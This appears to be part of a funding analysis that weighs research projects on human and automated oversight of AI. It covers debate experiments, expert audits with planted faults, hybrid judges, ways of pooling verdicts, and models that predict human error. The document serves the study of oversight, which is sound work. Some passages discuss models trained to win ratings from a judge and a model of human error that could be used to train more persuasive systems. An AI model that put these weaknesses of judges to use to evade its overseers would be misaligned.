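The table compares five projects that a funder or a laboratory could pay for next. The costs are rough estimates for a first useful result. They assume $5 for a short online verdict, $150 an hour for an expert and $150,000 a year for a researcher.

| Project | Decision it would inform | Cost of a first result | How long the result lasts | Who is better placed |
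|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lay studies of debate | Whether people should judge debates, and under what rules | $50,000 | Perhaps years for effects of format, but only a model release or two for accuracy | Outside group |
| Expert audits of real outputs | How many reviewers to use and how far to trust them | $130,000 within existing audits, $900,000 separately | Until the next major model | Laboratory, with an outsider setting the test |
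| Hybrid judges | Which cases people should see, and with what help | $585,000 for known answers alone | Until AI errors change | Outside group to build them, laboratory to use them |
| Pooling verdicts | How to combine several reviewers' verdicts | $40,000 with existing data, $60,000 with new data | Indefinitely for the arithmetic, less for how far errors overlap | Outside group |
| Models of human error | Which questions to keep away from people | $200,000 | Until the task or format changes | Outside group, with laboratory data |

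#### Large lay studies of debate

A laboratory deciding whether to show people debates needs to know whether debate beats consultancy, and also whether people who read a debate do better than people who simply see a leading model's answer. Online experiments can make the second comparison cheaply, with enough participants to detect a modest difference.

They can also test whether verdicts are stable. Many oversight protocols rely on the assumption that a small change to the input will not greatly change the result. UK AISI recommends testing this with people and knows of no earlier work on it. An experimenter could show all participants the same debate but reverse the order of the speakers for half of them. Detecting a ten-point shift would take about 780 people, who would cost about $3,900. If order alone moved verdicts that far, designers would have to show every debate in both orders or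 choose another protocol.

Universities can do this work well because they have ways to recruit participants and can publish a disappointing result without embarrassing an employer. They would need an AI lab's help with one valuable experiment, in which people are shown arguments from a model trained to win. For example, Google DeepMind could release critiques that persuaded its AI judge, and an outside team could test whether they also persuade mathematics students.

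#### Expert audits of real laboratory outputs

Studies of laypeople provide little evidence about the engineers who review AI agents' work. To measure how many faults those engineers catch, a laboratory could plant 100 known faults among the records they read. If one record in 20 contained a planted fault, the engineers would have to read 2,000 records. If each record took three hours, a separate study would cost $900,000 in experts' pay.

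The laboratory can do it much more cheaply if it already pays people to read such records. The only extra reading is then the 100 records with planted faults, which costs $45,000. Allowing another $45,000 for experts to invent the faults and $37,500 for three months of a researcher's time brings the total to about $130,000. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect.

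This assumes a laboratory with about a dozen full-time reviewers, because reading the ordinary records alone takes 5,700 hours and one person reads for about 500 hours in three months. A smaller team would need more time, or would see planted faults so often that the test no longer resembled its normal work.

The result would help the laboratory decide how many people should read each record. If one reviewer catches 80 per cent of faults, two working independently would catch 96 per cent. If one catches 50 per cent, four would catch 94 per cent. These figures assume that reviewers are no more likely to miss a fault that a colleague has missed, which the laboratory could check by giving some planted faults to several people.

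Outsiders rarely have access to these records, which may contain trade secrets or describe unreleased models. But an independent researcher should choose the faults and keep the answers secret until the test is over, because the reviewers' managers have a reason to choose faults that are easy to find. The catch rate would soon go out of date, but a laboratory that repeated the test with each major model would learn whether its reviewers were falling behind.

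#### Hybrid judges

A laboratory could use research on hybrid judges to decide which cases people should read and what help to give them. However, Xu and colleagues barely improved on the AI's accuracy. The results also may not last, because even a successful rule for choosing cases will stop working once a new model makes different mistakes or becomes confident about its old ones.

Sampura's existing funding also weakens the case for another grant. An extra $500,000 would increase its budget by about 5 per cent. The same money might do more good at a separate group that tested hybrid judges on one use, such as reviewing medical advice, or checked whether Sampura's leaderboard predicts performance in a laboratory. An outside group can build a hybrid judge from public models and paid participants, but only a laboratory can find out whether the judge still works when a model is being trained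 to get high ratings from it.

#### How to pool verdicts

Safety decisions often involve several people, and how a laboratory combines their opinions may matter as much as each person's ability. UK AISI proposes testing two ways of using reviewers' confidence. The first gives more weight to the verdicts a reviewer is surer of, so a verdict held with 95 per cent confidence counts more than one held with 55 per cent. The second gives less weight to overconfident reviewers, such as someone who claims to be 95 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Identifying those reviewers requires questions with known answers.

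The institute also asks how long judges should spend on each case. In theory they should decide very easy and very hard cases quickly, because more time adds little to an easy case and the verdict on a very hard one may remain close to a guess however long they look. If judges spend most of their time on the hardest cases, a laboratory could get better verdicts from the same number of paid hours by telling them when to stop.

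Much of this work could start with existing data. Many experiments record several people's verdicts and confidence on the same case, and a researcher could compare ways of combining these judgments in about three months. A new experiment would also be affordable. In the study by Carro and colleagues, three-person juries did about four to seven points better than single judges after a debate. Confirming a gain of five points would take at most about 1,500 juries, or 4,500 people, and $22,500 in pay.

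Discussion is more expensive to study because participants have to meet at the same time, but it is closer to how senior staff approve a model. An outside group could develop the methods. A laboratory could then ask its reviewers to write down their verdicts before they meet, which would show whether the meeting made them better or worse.

#### Models of human error

If a model could predict people's mistakes, designers could use it to see which questions to avoid. Building one would require many human verdicts. Getting verdicts from ten judges on each of 1,000 debates would cost $50,000, and a researcher's salary for a year would bring the total to $200,000. Ten verdicts give only a rough idea of how persuasive a single debate is, but the model could learn from patterns across all 1,000.

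For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave two researchers at King's College London £300,000 to develop ways of detecting deceptive or harmful behaviour in language models, according to the university's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025). Smaller groups are also seeking money to study how models learn from human preferences. *Faithful preference learning cognitively aligned post training*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek charitable funding, builds on earlier work that designs preference learning around human cognition. Work like this may help developers interpret raters' choices, even if it cannot predict what a safety reviewer will miss.

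Researchers would also have to choose which AI model to start from. A talk planned for the UK AISI workshop, by Marcel Binz of the research centre Helmholtz Munich, is titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like". Post-training is the stage at which developers make a model helpful and safe. If it does make models less human-like, the post-trained commercial models that researchers most often use as stand-ins for people may be among the least suitable.

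An accurate model of human error could help a developer test whether a protocol resists manipulation, but it would also be dangerous because anyone could use it to train a more persuasive system. A laboratory or public institute might therefore have to restrict access to it, although an outside group would still need enough access to test its predictions on new people.

### The case for automated oversight instead

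A better AI judge can improve more verdicts than a better human reviewer, because it can affect every verdict in training and people read only a few cases. Google DeepMind's debate training raised a model's peak accuracy by 2.1 points without human verdicts during training. In the three studies of routing, adding people to an AI judge gained 0.4 to 1.6 points. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gains from adding people also required hundreds of paid participants.

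Automated experiments are also easier to repeat, because a researcher can rerun them on a new model without recruiting anyone. Anthropic's research agents cost $4 an hour to run, so the $900,000 for a separate expert audit would buy 225,000 hours of an agent's work. Even if most of that work were poor, someone who expects rapid progress could reasonably think it would produce more useful results than 6,000 hours of people reading records.

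Some supporters of human studies also expect people's role in them to shrink. UK AISI suggests using human participants to test oversight protocols that language models can't yet carry out, a reason for using people that disappears as the models improve. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may eventually be the best judge of AI, but they think it is too early to assume so.

This argument is strong against research whose only purpose is to make human verdicts slightly more accurate. It is weaker as advice to a charity or a government, because AI labs already have reasons to pay for automated oversight. OpenAI says much of its internal alignment work is on methods that can keep pace with AI capabilities. Another $500,000 would make little difference there, but it would almost double the amount Open Philanthropy recommended for Recchia's programme.

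The argument also depends on researchers being able to tell when an AI judge has improved. Google DeepMind's team has suggested using a more powerful model as the standard on tasks without an answer key. For $75,000, two experts could spend half an hour checking each of 500 verdicts from that model. This would measure how often the model agrees with the experts, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A funder who prefers automated oversight could make the check a condition of the grant. The funder could also use any cases where the experts disagree with each other to estimate how reliable the experts' judgement is.
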